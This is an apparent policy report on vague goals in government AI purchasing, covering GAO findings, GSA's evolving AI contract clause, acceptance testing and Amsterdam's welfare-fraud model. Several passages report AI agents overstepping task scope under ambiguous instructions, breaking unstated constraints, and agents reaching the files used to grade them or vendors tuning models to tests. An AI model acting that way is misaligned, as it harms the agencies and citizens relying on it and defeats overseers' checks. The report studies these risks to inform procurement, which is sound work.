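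An AI system also repeats its errors. Suppose 500 officers decide 400,000 claims a year, and 1 percent of claims involve a particular injury. An officer who misunderstands the rule for that injury will mishandle about 8 claims a year. If one AI system decides every claim and misapplies the rule, it will mishandle 4,000. But an auditor is more likely to notice 4,000 identical errors, and one correction can stop the error from recurring, whereas retraining 500 officers takes much longer.

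Many AI agents don't behave identically each time they attempt the same task. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with vague or incomplete instructions and ran them three times on each. Agents using one DeepSeek model succeeded at least once on 40 percent of the tasks, but all three times on only 11 percent. A vendor's single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a system works.

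Software also changes faster than a workforce, since an update can change a model overnight, while a hospital's staff changes gradually. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements such as giving a summary first or warning travelers about the weather. The newer version did worse in 23 percent of cases. After one update, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Drops of more than 20 percentage points were almost twice as common for requirements left out of the instructions as for those stated in them, because developers have little reason to preserve behavior that no customer asked for in writing. That reason still applies, though these models are now old and newer ones may be more stable.

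### What AI systems do with vague instructions

An experienced official who receives a vague instruction already knows a lot of what it leaves out, such as which records are confidential and what her manager meant last time. *AM-Bench* is the most useful evidence on how AI agents perform without such knowledge. Huang and colleagues took 48 tasks, such as setting access permissions on folders, and wrote seven versions of each task's instructions. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous, or left them out. Each version ran on 20 combinations of a model and the software that controls it, for 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents completed the task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any missing from the instructions they received.

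| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The last row shows that when the instructions omitted the rules, every agent that finished the work broke at least one of them. An agency that checked only whether the work was finished would see no drop in performance. An omitted goal is much easier to notice because the work usually doesn't get done.

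The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since nobody can obey a rule they have never heard of, and Huang and colleagues didn't test people. They also didn't answer the agents' questions, so some tasks went unfinished because the agents were sensibly cautious. Huang and colleagues estimated that complete answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when goals were missing, but only to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing, mostly because agents seldom ask about a rule if nothing in the task suggests that it exists.

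When instructions do look ambiguous, agents tend to guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents 2,208 differently worded instructions for tasks such as deleting old files, and let them act without asking permission. In 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. They were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents had to interpret words such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. Some chose the safer meaning, but none of the agents in those cases pointed out that the word had two meanings.

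*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when asked the question itself. An official could therefore ask a model to list the possible readings of a draft requirement before she publishes it.

People often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied conversations in which one person told another what to build, and found that the builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording, though the models sometimes did. So the official's advantage is probably that she has better grounds for her guesses, not that she asks more questions.

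Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without instructions, models met 41 percent of requirements almost every time. The share was 71 percent for format requirements, because most users want much the same format, and 23 percent for requirements that apply only in certain situations. Such conditional requirements are common in benefits work, where the right decision may depend on whether a veteran's records burned in a fire.

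A wrong guess can also be hard to detect from the result. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as a time period or a technical term from questions for research agents, which search for sources and write reports. The reports met users' needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before. An auditor who checked only the citations would have approved a well-supported answer to the wrong question. The agents usually showed no sign of having detected the missing details.

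### Which lessons carry over

The table compares vendors and AI systems with the officials in the earlier evidence. "Stronger" means the lesson matters more for them than it did for officials.

| Lesson from officials | Vendors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Measure outcomes where possible, and check that proxies track them | Carries over | Carries over, as the health-care algorithm shows |
| Specific targets improve performance by directing effort | Carries over | Weaker, since software needs no motivation |
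| Some ambiguity leaves useful room for judgment | Weaker, since vendors may choose the cheapest reading | Weaker, since systems guess and their guesses change between versions |
| Rewarding a measure draws effort from what nobody measures | Probably stronger, since profit depends on the measure | Stronger where training relies on a single score |
| People who care about the goal limit the damage | Probably weaker | Varies greatly with the developer's training |
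| Public rankings push organizations to improve | Probably carries over | Applies only to the developer |
| Whoever is judged shouldn't control the data | Carries over | Stronger, since agents may reach the grader |
| Outside checks reduce gaming | Carries over | Stronger, since tests are cheap to repeat, but each new version needs them |

The lesson about rewards comes from Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks. It fits AI training closely in one respect, because training doesn't reward thoroughness if the score doesn't measure it. An inspector starts with professional habits that keep her from rushing every visit. An AI model also has habits from its earlier training, but the agency that buys it usually didn't choose them and can't easily inspect them. Gray Swan's results suggest that these habits can be strong in one model and weak in another.

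Public rankings could help with that, as one did with Wisconsin's hospitals, because AI developers presumably don't want their models ranked worst for cheating. But a ranking is also a measure, and developers could game it by training their models to recognize its scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private partly to keep them out of training data.

The lesson about deliberate ambiguity changes most when applied to AI systems. Congress can leave a question to an agency's staff because they have relevant experience and answer to someone. An AI system may settle the same question differently after an update, even though no official decided that it should. But writing down everything can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could drop by as much as 19 percent as they added more of them to the instructions. Newer models can probably handle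 more requirements, but the finding resembles Behn's warning about managers with too many measures. An agency would do better to state its constraints and exceptions, which systems guess badly, leave out the conventions that systems reliably follow, and test both whenever the software changes. Where the law leaves a question open, the system should pass the case to an official.

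## Goal ambiguity in government AI contracts

AI systems tend to guess at whatever their instructions leave out, so an agency needs to decide what it wants before it buys one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at five agencies said they had trouble defining requirements and contract terms. The report examines 13 AI purchases at four of them: the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies can use. Auditors read 44 contracts and other agreements from 2018 to 2025, and also interviewed officials at the fifth agency, the Commerce Department.

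That agreement partly reflects how GAO worked. The auditors started with problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas, and then confirmed that each area was a problem at all five. They also chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common vague contracts are. It is more useful for understanding how contracts become vague and what problems result.

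### How AI contracts end up vague

Maven is a military system that analyzes imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The vendors worked in short cycles and had to make a delivery to the government every week. Officials told GAO that they couldn't hold the vendors accountable for these deliveries because the contracts didn't clearly define what a delivery had to achieve. They are now adding metrics and requirements for the model's performance before awarding follow-on contracts.

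This doesn't prove that the department was wrong to start the way it did. GAO had no similar program with detailed requirements to compare Maven with, and an agency that has never used such a system may not know what level of accuracy to ask for. A loose early contract can help the agency find out, if it is short and the next one is stricter. Maven's contracts did become stricter, but apparently because officials had run into trouble rather than by plan.

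When GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, the vendor included a customer service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. An official accepting the software therefore had no requirement against which to check the chatbot's answers. GAO sees some benefit in letting vendors introduce AI this way, because agencies get new capabilities sooner. But if the contract has no terms for AI, the agency may face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time.

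Some agencies wanted better terms and couldn't get them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because awarding a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add. VA officials buying software to help process benefit claims found that the department's standard contract language for AI was out of date. They also struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. This fits Lee's finding that agencies with more analysts have clearer indicators.

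Agencies might get better at this if they recorded what they learned, but none of the four whose purchases GAO studied did so systematically. VA paid for a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. It retired the system in January 2023, before putting it into use, because the system didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Officials didn't record any lessons, although VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention. Each new team may therefore have to work out for itself how much a new tool must improve on existing ones.

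### OMB's advice on writing requirements

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from OMB's director known as M-25-22, directs agencies to give vendors "clear and specific requirements". It applies to contracts that agencies advertise or renew from September 30, 2025. All the contracts in GAO's sample are older, so they show why agencies needed the instruction but not whether it works.

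The memorandum also strongly encourages performance-based acquisition, which leaves the method to the vendor. Vought warns that traditional statements of work can contain unnecessary or overly limiting requirements. Agencies following this advice would write less down, which at first seems to conflict with the memorandum's advice to write more.

An agency can specify the results it needs and let the vendor choose the methods. FEMA, for example, used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse on images from regions unlike those in its training data. FEMA could have covered both problems with a requirement like this one, in which the numbers are invented: "The system must correctly classify the damage to at least 90 percent of houses, 90 percent of apartment buildings and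 90 percent of mobile homes in each region where FEMA operates." This is much more specific than "assess damage accurately", and a vendor could still use any model it liked.

The advice to write clear requirements and the advice to focus on outcomes are harder to reconcile when nobody agrees on how to measure the outcome. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot that gives "helpful" answers. It can easily specify which documents the chatbot must search, but defining helpfulness precisely takes much more work. An official in a hurry could follow the advice on clarity by prescribing the method, or the advice on outcomes by requiring only "helpful" answers. M-25-22 gives her some guidance on priorities, because clear requirements are a "must" and performance-based methods are only strongly recommended.

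The timing of the requirements also creates tension. M-25-22 suggests that a quality assurance surveillance plan can help when an agency struggles to define measures before it invites bids, because the agency and the vendor can negotiate the plan. The vendor probably knows better than the agency what its system can do and how to measure it, but it also has a reason to propose measures that make it look good. An agency that can't define success on its own may not be able to tell good measures from ones that merely flatter the vendor. M-25-22 addresses part of this risk by requiring agencies to consider carefully whether a measure tracks the outcome they want before they tie payments to it.

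To help prevent surprises like GSA's chatbot, agencies should also consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features, and should decide whether bidders must disclose any AI they use to carry out a contract.

### How "unbiased" became a contract term

The officials buying VA's claims software told GAO that they would welcome standard government-wide contract language. GSA has since written a standard clause for AI, and the clause's history shows what can happen when an agency has to turn a vague mandate into a contract term.

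A July 2025 executive order was meant to stop the government from buying AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The order allows agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In December 2025, OMB told agencies to revise their purchasing policies accordingly and set out what AI contractors would have to document and disclose.

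In March 2026, GSA published its first draft of the clause, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft is mostly about who owns and protects government data, but one paragraph sets out the principles. The system must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and it must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The draft defines 12 terms, including "data" and "government", but not "truthful", "neutral" or "bias".

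A second draft followed in June, and GSA issued the current version at the end of September as a class deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking. That version took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause now covers purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and of products in which an LLM is a material feature, if government data passes through the model.

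| Term | March draft | June draft | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the vendor must try | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| What the model must be or do | Be truthful and neutral, and not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | The same, without the example | Prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty |
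| When the government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| What the vendor pays toward shutting the system down if the government ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Reasonable costs, up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | No more than 25 percent of the value of the affected order |

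The June change from "commercial efforts to ensure" to "ensure" mattered a lot to vendors. A company that resold someone else's model could no longer excuse a failure by citing the developer's commercial practices, as the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, FedScoop, 2026) quotes the October version, which requires the vendor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to do what the last column of the table describes. GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Vendors must still explain on request how they test for compliance with those principles, but the clause no longer lists them, so a vendor would have to look them up in the executive order.

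### Scoring the three versions

Chun and Rainey designed their four dimensions of ambiguity for agencies' goals, but each can also be used to examine a contract clause. The scores in this table are judgments about how much room for interpretation the wording leaves, and another reader could reasonably set some of them a step higher or lower.

| Dimension | Question about the clause | March | June | October |
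|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension | What does the duty mean? | High | Very high | Medium |
| Directive | What must the vendor do to comply? | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluative | How will anyone judge success? | High | High | High |
| Priority | Which demand comes first? | High | High | Medium |

**Mission comprehension ambiguity** rose in June because GSA deleted the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but kept the phrase "ideological dogmas". The reference was contentious, but it was the only example of what the phrase meant. In October GSA dropped the phrase too. People still disagree about what "objectivity" requires, but "accuracy" has a fairly clear ordinary meaning.

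Chun and Rainey's own measure of this dimension, the fog index, gives the opposite result. The passage on accuracy scores about 24 in March and about 33 in October, mainly because GSA merged two sentences into one. The longer sentence is ambiguous in a way the index can't detect. The vendor must use reasonable efforts toward accuracy "and must acknowledge uncertainty". A strict reader could conclude that the vendor only has to try to be accurate, but the model has to acknowledge uncertainty every time. GSA probably didn't mean that, since no developer could guarantee it.

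**Directive ambiguity** was lowest in the June draft, which listed several ways a vendor might introduce partisan judgments, including through its choice of training data and its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). A vendor could at least have used this as a checklist. The October version mentions design, training and configuration but does not specify what to do at each stage.

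"Ensure" is also clearer than "reasonable efforts", since it leaves no doubt about how hard the vendor must try. Vendors still had good reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because a contract that firmly requires an undefined result leaves the vendor with all the risk of guessing wrong. Under an effort standard, the vendor can defend itself by showing that it did what other competent vendors do.

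**Evaluative ambiguity** hardly changed between the March and October texts. Both allow the government to assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors" that it determines. None of these has a measure or a passing score, so the clause would score 100 on Chun and Rainey's percentage scale.

**Priority ambiguity** fell because GSA removed the demand for neutrality, which could conflict with the other demands. Suppose a user asks whether a politician's claim about crime rates is true, and it is false. An accurate answer will help the politician's opponents and may therefore seem partisan. The March and June drafts required the model to be both truthful and neutral, but GSA didn't specify in either draft which mattered more. The October version requires only accuracy and objectivity, but the conflict could return when the government tests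 for "unsolicited ideological content".

GSA thus reduced ambiguity mainly by deleting requirements, and did little to clarify how to judge whether the remaining ones were met. This evaluative ambiguity is the kind most worth removing, and GSA could have reduced it without changing the executive order.

### The case for open wording

GSA has given few reasons of its own. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which published the June draft, said only that the agency wanted comments because of the "complexity of the issue". A spokesperson later told FedScoop that the revisions were meant to reduce duplicative burdens, clarify definitions and improve "commercial workability". But officials' experience and the public comments suggest three arguments.

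One reason to leave a passing score out of an AI contract is that the technology changes quickly. VA's leaders told GAO that a contract under the usual rules can take two years to award. If an agency set a passing score at the start, every model on the market might exceed it by the time the work began. A GSA official compared today's AI market to the early search engines and warned against committing to the next AltaVista. This is a good argument against naming a particular model or fixing a score for years, but a weaker one against having any score, since a contract can name a measure and let the agency raise the passing level each year.

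Vague wording may also make gaming harder. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies and opposed much of the June draft, recognized that the government might not want developers to build models just to pass its tests. But the government can keep the test questions secret and still tell vendors what it will measure and what score they need, much as Bevan and Hood recommended for health inspections.

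The argument from bargaining is the strongest. GSA has to carry out the president's order, but many vendors say they can't promise what it requires. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors use or adapt other companies' models and can't guarantee those models are neutral. An exact definition of neutrality would have forced either GSA or the vendors to back down in public. The phrase "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy is loose enough that GSA can say it has followed the order and vendors can sign. As with a vague statute, though, someone will have to decide later what the phrase requires.

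The bargaining also shows that each side wanted precise obligations for the other and flexibility for itself. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to limit vendors' duties to the flexible standard of "commercially reasonable efforts". It also asked the government to replace undisclosed evaluation methods with widely available ones, which would make the government's side of the contract more exact. The June draft had imposed a strict duty on vendors and let the government use secret tests. In October the vendors gained some flexibility, and the government gave up little of its own.

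### The case against open wording

The main objection is that vendors can't predict what the government will do. Under the June draft, the government had to show a vendor the basis for its judgment only when it was preparing to end the contract over bias. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that a company could work hard to follow a reasonable interpretation of the principles and still lose its contract because an official read them differently. Two agencies could disagree about the same model, or one agency could change its mind after an election. The draft also gave vendors no minimum time to fix a problem before the government could end the contract.

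The association expected companies to charge more to cover this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has a $2 million order, estimates a 5 percent chance that the government will terminate it for cause, and expects that shutting the system down would cost $3 million. Under the March draft, the vendor would want to add about $150,000 to its price. The October cap limits its share of the shutdown costs to $500,000, so it would add only $25,000, a little over 1 percent of the order. The cap removes most of this risk, but it doesn't cover the work the vendor would lose, or the damage to its reputation if other customers heard that the government had found its model biased.

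Small companies probably suffer most, because they can't afford a large loss on one contract or lawyers to interpret vague terms. If they don't bid, the government will have fewer vendors to choose from, which M-25-22 was supposed to prevent. None of the commenters measured how many companies would leave or how much prices would rise, and all of them had an interest in milder terms.

Some of their complaints were also exaggerated. The association argued that almost every model would violate the June draft, because it forbade vendors to intentionally embed ideological judgments through their choice of training data, and every developer chooses its data intentionally. But a developer that leaves out a website because it is full of spam hasn't made an ideological judgment. Proving that a choice wasn't ideological is the more serious difficulty, because, as the association notes, companies that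 build on another developer's openly published model often can't find out how that developer chose its data.

Civil liberties groups worry more about political pressure than about prices. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that testing for bias is reasonable, but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Officials could use the phrase to reject views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that even the duty of accuracy leaves "a little bit of room" to coerce a vendor, though much less than the drafts did. The October version also lets the government suspend a model at any time, while the drafts implied that it could do so only for a performance problem. If an agency suspended a model for political reasons, the vendor would struggle to show that the agency had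 broken the contract.

GSA clarified other parts of the clause after vendors complained, so complexity alone can't explain why its standards for bias remain vague. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement cited M-25-22's demand for clear requirements when it criticized the June draft, which exempted any LLM "embedded in a common commercial product" without defining the phrase. On one reading, a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT could have been exempt, while a little-known model for doctors would have had to comply. In October GSA replaced this exemption with a test of whether the LLM is a material feature of the product the government is buying. Officials can still disagree about what "material" means, but whether the clause applies no longer depends on how popular the product is.

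The best example is "government usage context", a phrase that the March draft used without defining it. Vendors wanted to keep technical records, such as logs, but the government didn't want those records to reveal what it was doing. For instance, a log might show that one office had started to ask about the same company every night, which could expose an investigation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed three questions at a public session in July:

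- Is the information tied to the government's use of the system?
- Does it reveal how the government operates?
- Could someone reach that conclusion from several records together, even if no single record reveals it?

GSA's final definition uses almost the same criteria. A vendor can apply it to a particular log and get an answer, which no one can do with "unsolicited ideological content".

Bias is harder to define than logs, because people who disagree about ideology disagree about what is true or important, while disagreements about logs are mostly about where to draw a line. Tillipman said the changes to the bias terms reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But the government still plans to test for bias, so its staff will have to decide what counts as a wrong answer. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to give vendors a general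 description of the benchmarks when they sign, and not to change it afterwards. That would be a modest step, because the government has to write the description for its own testers anyway.

Vendors also disputed who should carry out the duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 75 comments on the June draft arrived by the August deadline. Palantir, which lets customers run other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything those models do. Nvidia objected to putting duties on developers who publish models for anyone to download and may never see any government data. Both objections are reasonable, but if neither company is responsible, an agency that gets a biased or inaccurate answer cannot hold anyone accountable. GSA's solution was to pass duties down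 only to subcontractors that handle government data, and to require the main contractor to use "best efforts" in vetting them. This makes it fairly clear whom the agency should contact first, but the contractor may still be unable to fix the model.

### How the European Union handles accuracy

The EU's AI Act contains a duty that looks just as vague, but provides ways to make it more exact. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, and the law presumes that a company following an official standard has met the corresponding duty. The company must also state the system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use.

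Both methods have weaknesses. Standards take years to write, and the European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. Companies' own experts help write them, so the choice of what counts as accurate moves to committees that few citizens have heard of. A company that picks its own metric may pick a flattering one. Still, a published number gives the buyer something to check, which a promise of "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy does not.

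The EU's model clauses for buying AI address a problem closer to GSA's. A network of public buyers developed them with support from the European Commission, and agencies can choose whether to use them. The version for high-risk systems repeats the duty of appropriate accuracy but adds annexes where the buyer and supplier specify the levels and metrics for their system. GSA's March draft was less flexible. It let the parties revise the terms on data, privacy and portability for an individual order, but not the terms on the principles and the government's tests.

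The European design makes sense because accuracy means something different for a system that finds damaged houses than for a chatbot, so no general clause could set one number for both. American agencies can do something similar by keeping the general clause short and putting the numbers in each order's work statement. An annex doesn't supply expertise, though. The officials who bought VA's claims software would still have needed someone who knew what accuracy requirements to write in one.

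## Acceptance tests and audits of government AI

If a contract requires only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, the agency's testers have to decide what counts as accurate during the acceptance test, and auditors may have to decide again years later. Neither group can reach a finding more exact than its criteria. If FEMA's contract required only accurate damage assessments, an auditor who found that the tool classified 84 percent of mobile homes correctly couldn't say whether that was good enough.

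### What auditors do when a contract has no criteria

Auditors who have no criteria for judging a system often examine how the agency manages it instead. For its 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO took criteria from OMB's memorandum M-25-22 and recommended that four agencies require officials to record what they learn from buying AI. That recommendation is clear and easy to act on, but GAO couldn't tell from reading contracts and interviewing officials whether any of the 13 systems in the review gave correct answers.

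New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a similar audit of state agencies in 2025. The agencies used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driver's license applications. The auditors found "insufficient central guidance and oversight", Government Technology reported. An agency could correct every fault that such an audit found and still run software that wrongly flags license applications as fraudulent.

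General guidance can be a loose criterion too. Under M-25-22, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable," test the systems that vendors propose before choosing one. In its summary of the memorandum, GAO lists this testing among the things agencies "are encouraged" to do. An auditor could use the original wording to require an agency to explain why it hadn't tested, but would have little basis for criticism under the summary.

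Some laws let auditors choose their own criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that New York City's rules on hiring software let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same software, and a company could hire the one whose method suited it better. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European laws are often vague about what "auditing" an AI means.

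### What makes a test sound

An acceptance test is a proxy for how a system will perform in use, so it can mislead in the same ways as other proxies.

The cases in an acceptance test should resemble the real caseload and come in similar proportions. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of faulty benefit applications and wrongly flags 20 percent of sound ones. If half the applications in the test are faulty, 80 percent of the model's flags will be right. If only 7 percent of real applications are faulty, about 23 percent of its flags will be right. An agency that relied on the test would therefore expect far fewer wasted investigations than it would get.

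The test should also cover everything that matters. The hospital software that predicted patients' costs would have passed a test of cost predictions, but only a measure of illness revealed its bias.

Finally, the vendor should not be able to fit the system to the test. If developers know the 1,000 test cases, they can adjust a model until it gets those cases right without making it better at the next 1,000. They may do this without intending to cheat, since it is natural to keep fixing the errors they can see. The problem is worse when an AI agent can access the files used to grade it.

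### Keeping test data from the vendor

Vought addresses the first and last of these conditions in M-25-22. When an agency evaluates a system independently, it "must" use data it has defined itself. The data "should" be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system handles in use. Because this second provision says only "should", an agency could let the vendor see its test cases without breaking a rule.

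Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every three or six months, and vendors must give the agency the access and time to do so. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short.

An agency may let the vendor run the tests when that is the most appropriate option. It must then oversee the testing closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. Such detail would expose invented results, but not necessarily selective reporting. A vendor could run a test five times and submit only the best result, so the agency should ask for the results of every run.

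Test questions are hard to keep secret when the AI runs on the vendor's own computers, because every question passes through them. After one round of testing, the vendor may have a copy of the whole test. M-25-22 offers some protection: it says agencies should make sure that contracts forbid vendors to train commercial AI on nonpublic government data without consent, and should consider testing proposed systems on government computers. Even so, it would be prudent to treat a test case as partly exposed once the vendor's system has processed it, and to keep a supply of fresh ones.

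### GAO's findings on testing

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI, both before and after awarding a contract. Officials at NIST said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Such tests may never exist, because a good test of face matching at airports does not measure the quality of a chatbot's advice on benefits. Each agency must therefore write much of its own test, but all five said they had too little access to data scientists and other experts.

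An agency also needs the right to run the test. FEMA bought its planning tool through an existing contract that did not let it require the vendor to do further testing after the award to improve the tool's planning features. GAO lists this as a problem with contract approaches rather than with testing, which seems right, because FEMA had given up the chance to require the tests before its officials wanted them. In February 2026, the officials told GAO that FEMA had retired the tool.

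Other programs planned their testing earlier. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, and GSA runs the same tests on leading models over time. Its officials said they need the results to judge whether a new version justifies its price, which is often much higher. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GAO did not report how the systems scored, so it isn't clear how much the tests improved these choices.

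### Why agencies can't rely on public benchmarks

An agency without data scientists might be tempted to rely on a published benchmark. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether any benchmark for AI agents would be good enough. They drew on research in public administration to decide what such a benchmark needs:

- **Process:** its tasks depend on one another, as they do when an office gathers evidence and then decides a claim.
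- **Realism:** it uses real tasks and realistic data.
- **Public-sector relevance:** its tasks occur in government or face the same legal demands.
- **Cost:** it reports how much the agent costs to run.
- **Fairness:** it reports whether the agent treats different groups of people fairly.

The first criterion matters in practice. Reviewers of past failures often blame governments for focusing on the moment of decision and neglecting the steps before and after it. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the example of Michigan's unemployment system, through which the state falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud.

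One study used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers against the criteria and found no benchmark that met them all. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering fields such as courts, logistics and climate finance. About 21 percent of papers reported cost and 2 percent reported fairness, but only one reported both.

The model's labels were not always reliable. The researchers labeled 54 papers by hand, and where labels could be compared, the model's matched theirs perfectly on cost but poorly on whether a benchmark was process-based. The model applied that label about three times as often as they did. It was stricter on public-sector relevance, so it may have missed some useful benchmarks. The count of eight is therefore uncertain, but the main conclusion is more reliable because so few papers reported fairness at all.

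Rystrøm and colleagues did not consider whether anyone could build a benchmark that met every criterion, and they accept that less complete ones can still be informative. But even an ideal benchmark would become a poor acceptance test once published, because vendors could train on it. An agency can reasonably use public benchmarks to decide which products to try, and then test those products on its own cases.

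### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam did most of what experts recommend, and its model still failed. When people there apply for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank records or visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

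The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. A council that represented welfare recipients persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

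#### The choice of a fairness measure

The many ways to measure whether a model like this treats groups fairly can give conflicting results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
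| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong.

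The city chose to equalize the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. That meant accepting a wider gap in the false discovery rate. Suppose the model had still flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 13.7 percent of them, the same as for Dutch applicants. Its false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen to about 26 percent, and the gap between the groups on that measure would have grown from 6 points to 14. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, so someone has to choose which to equalize. Amsterdam at least made that choice openly and gave its reason.

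#### From the first tests to the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few governments do before they automate a job. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

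The developers then gave less weight in training to past non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly eliminated the gap. The model's treatment of full-time parents got worse, but the city had set out to correct only the bias by nationality.

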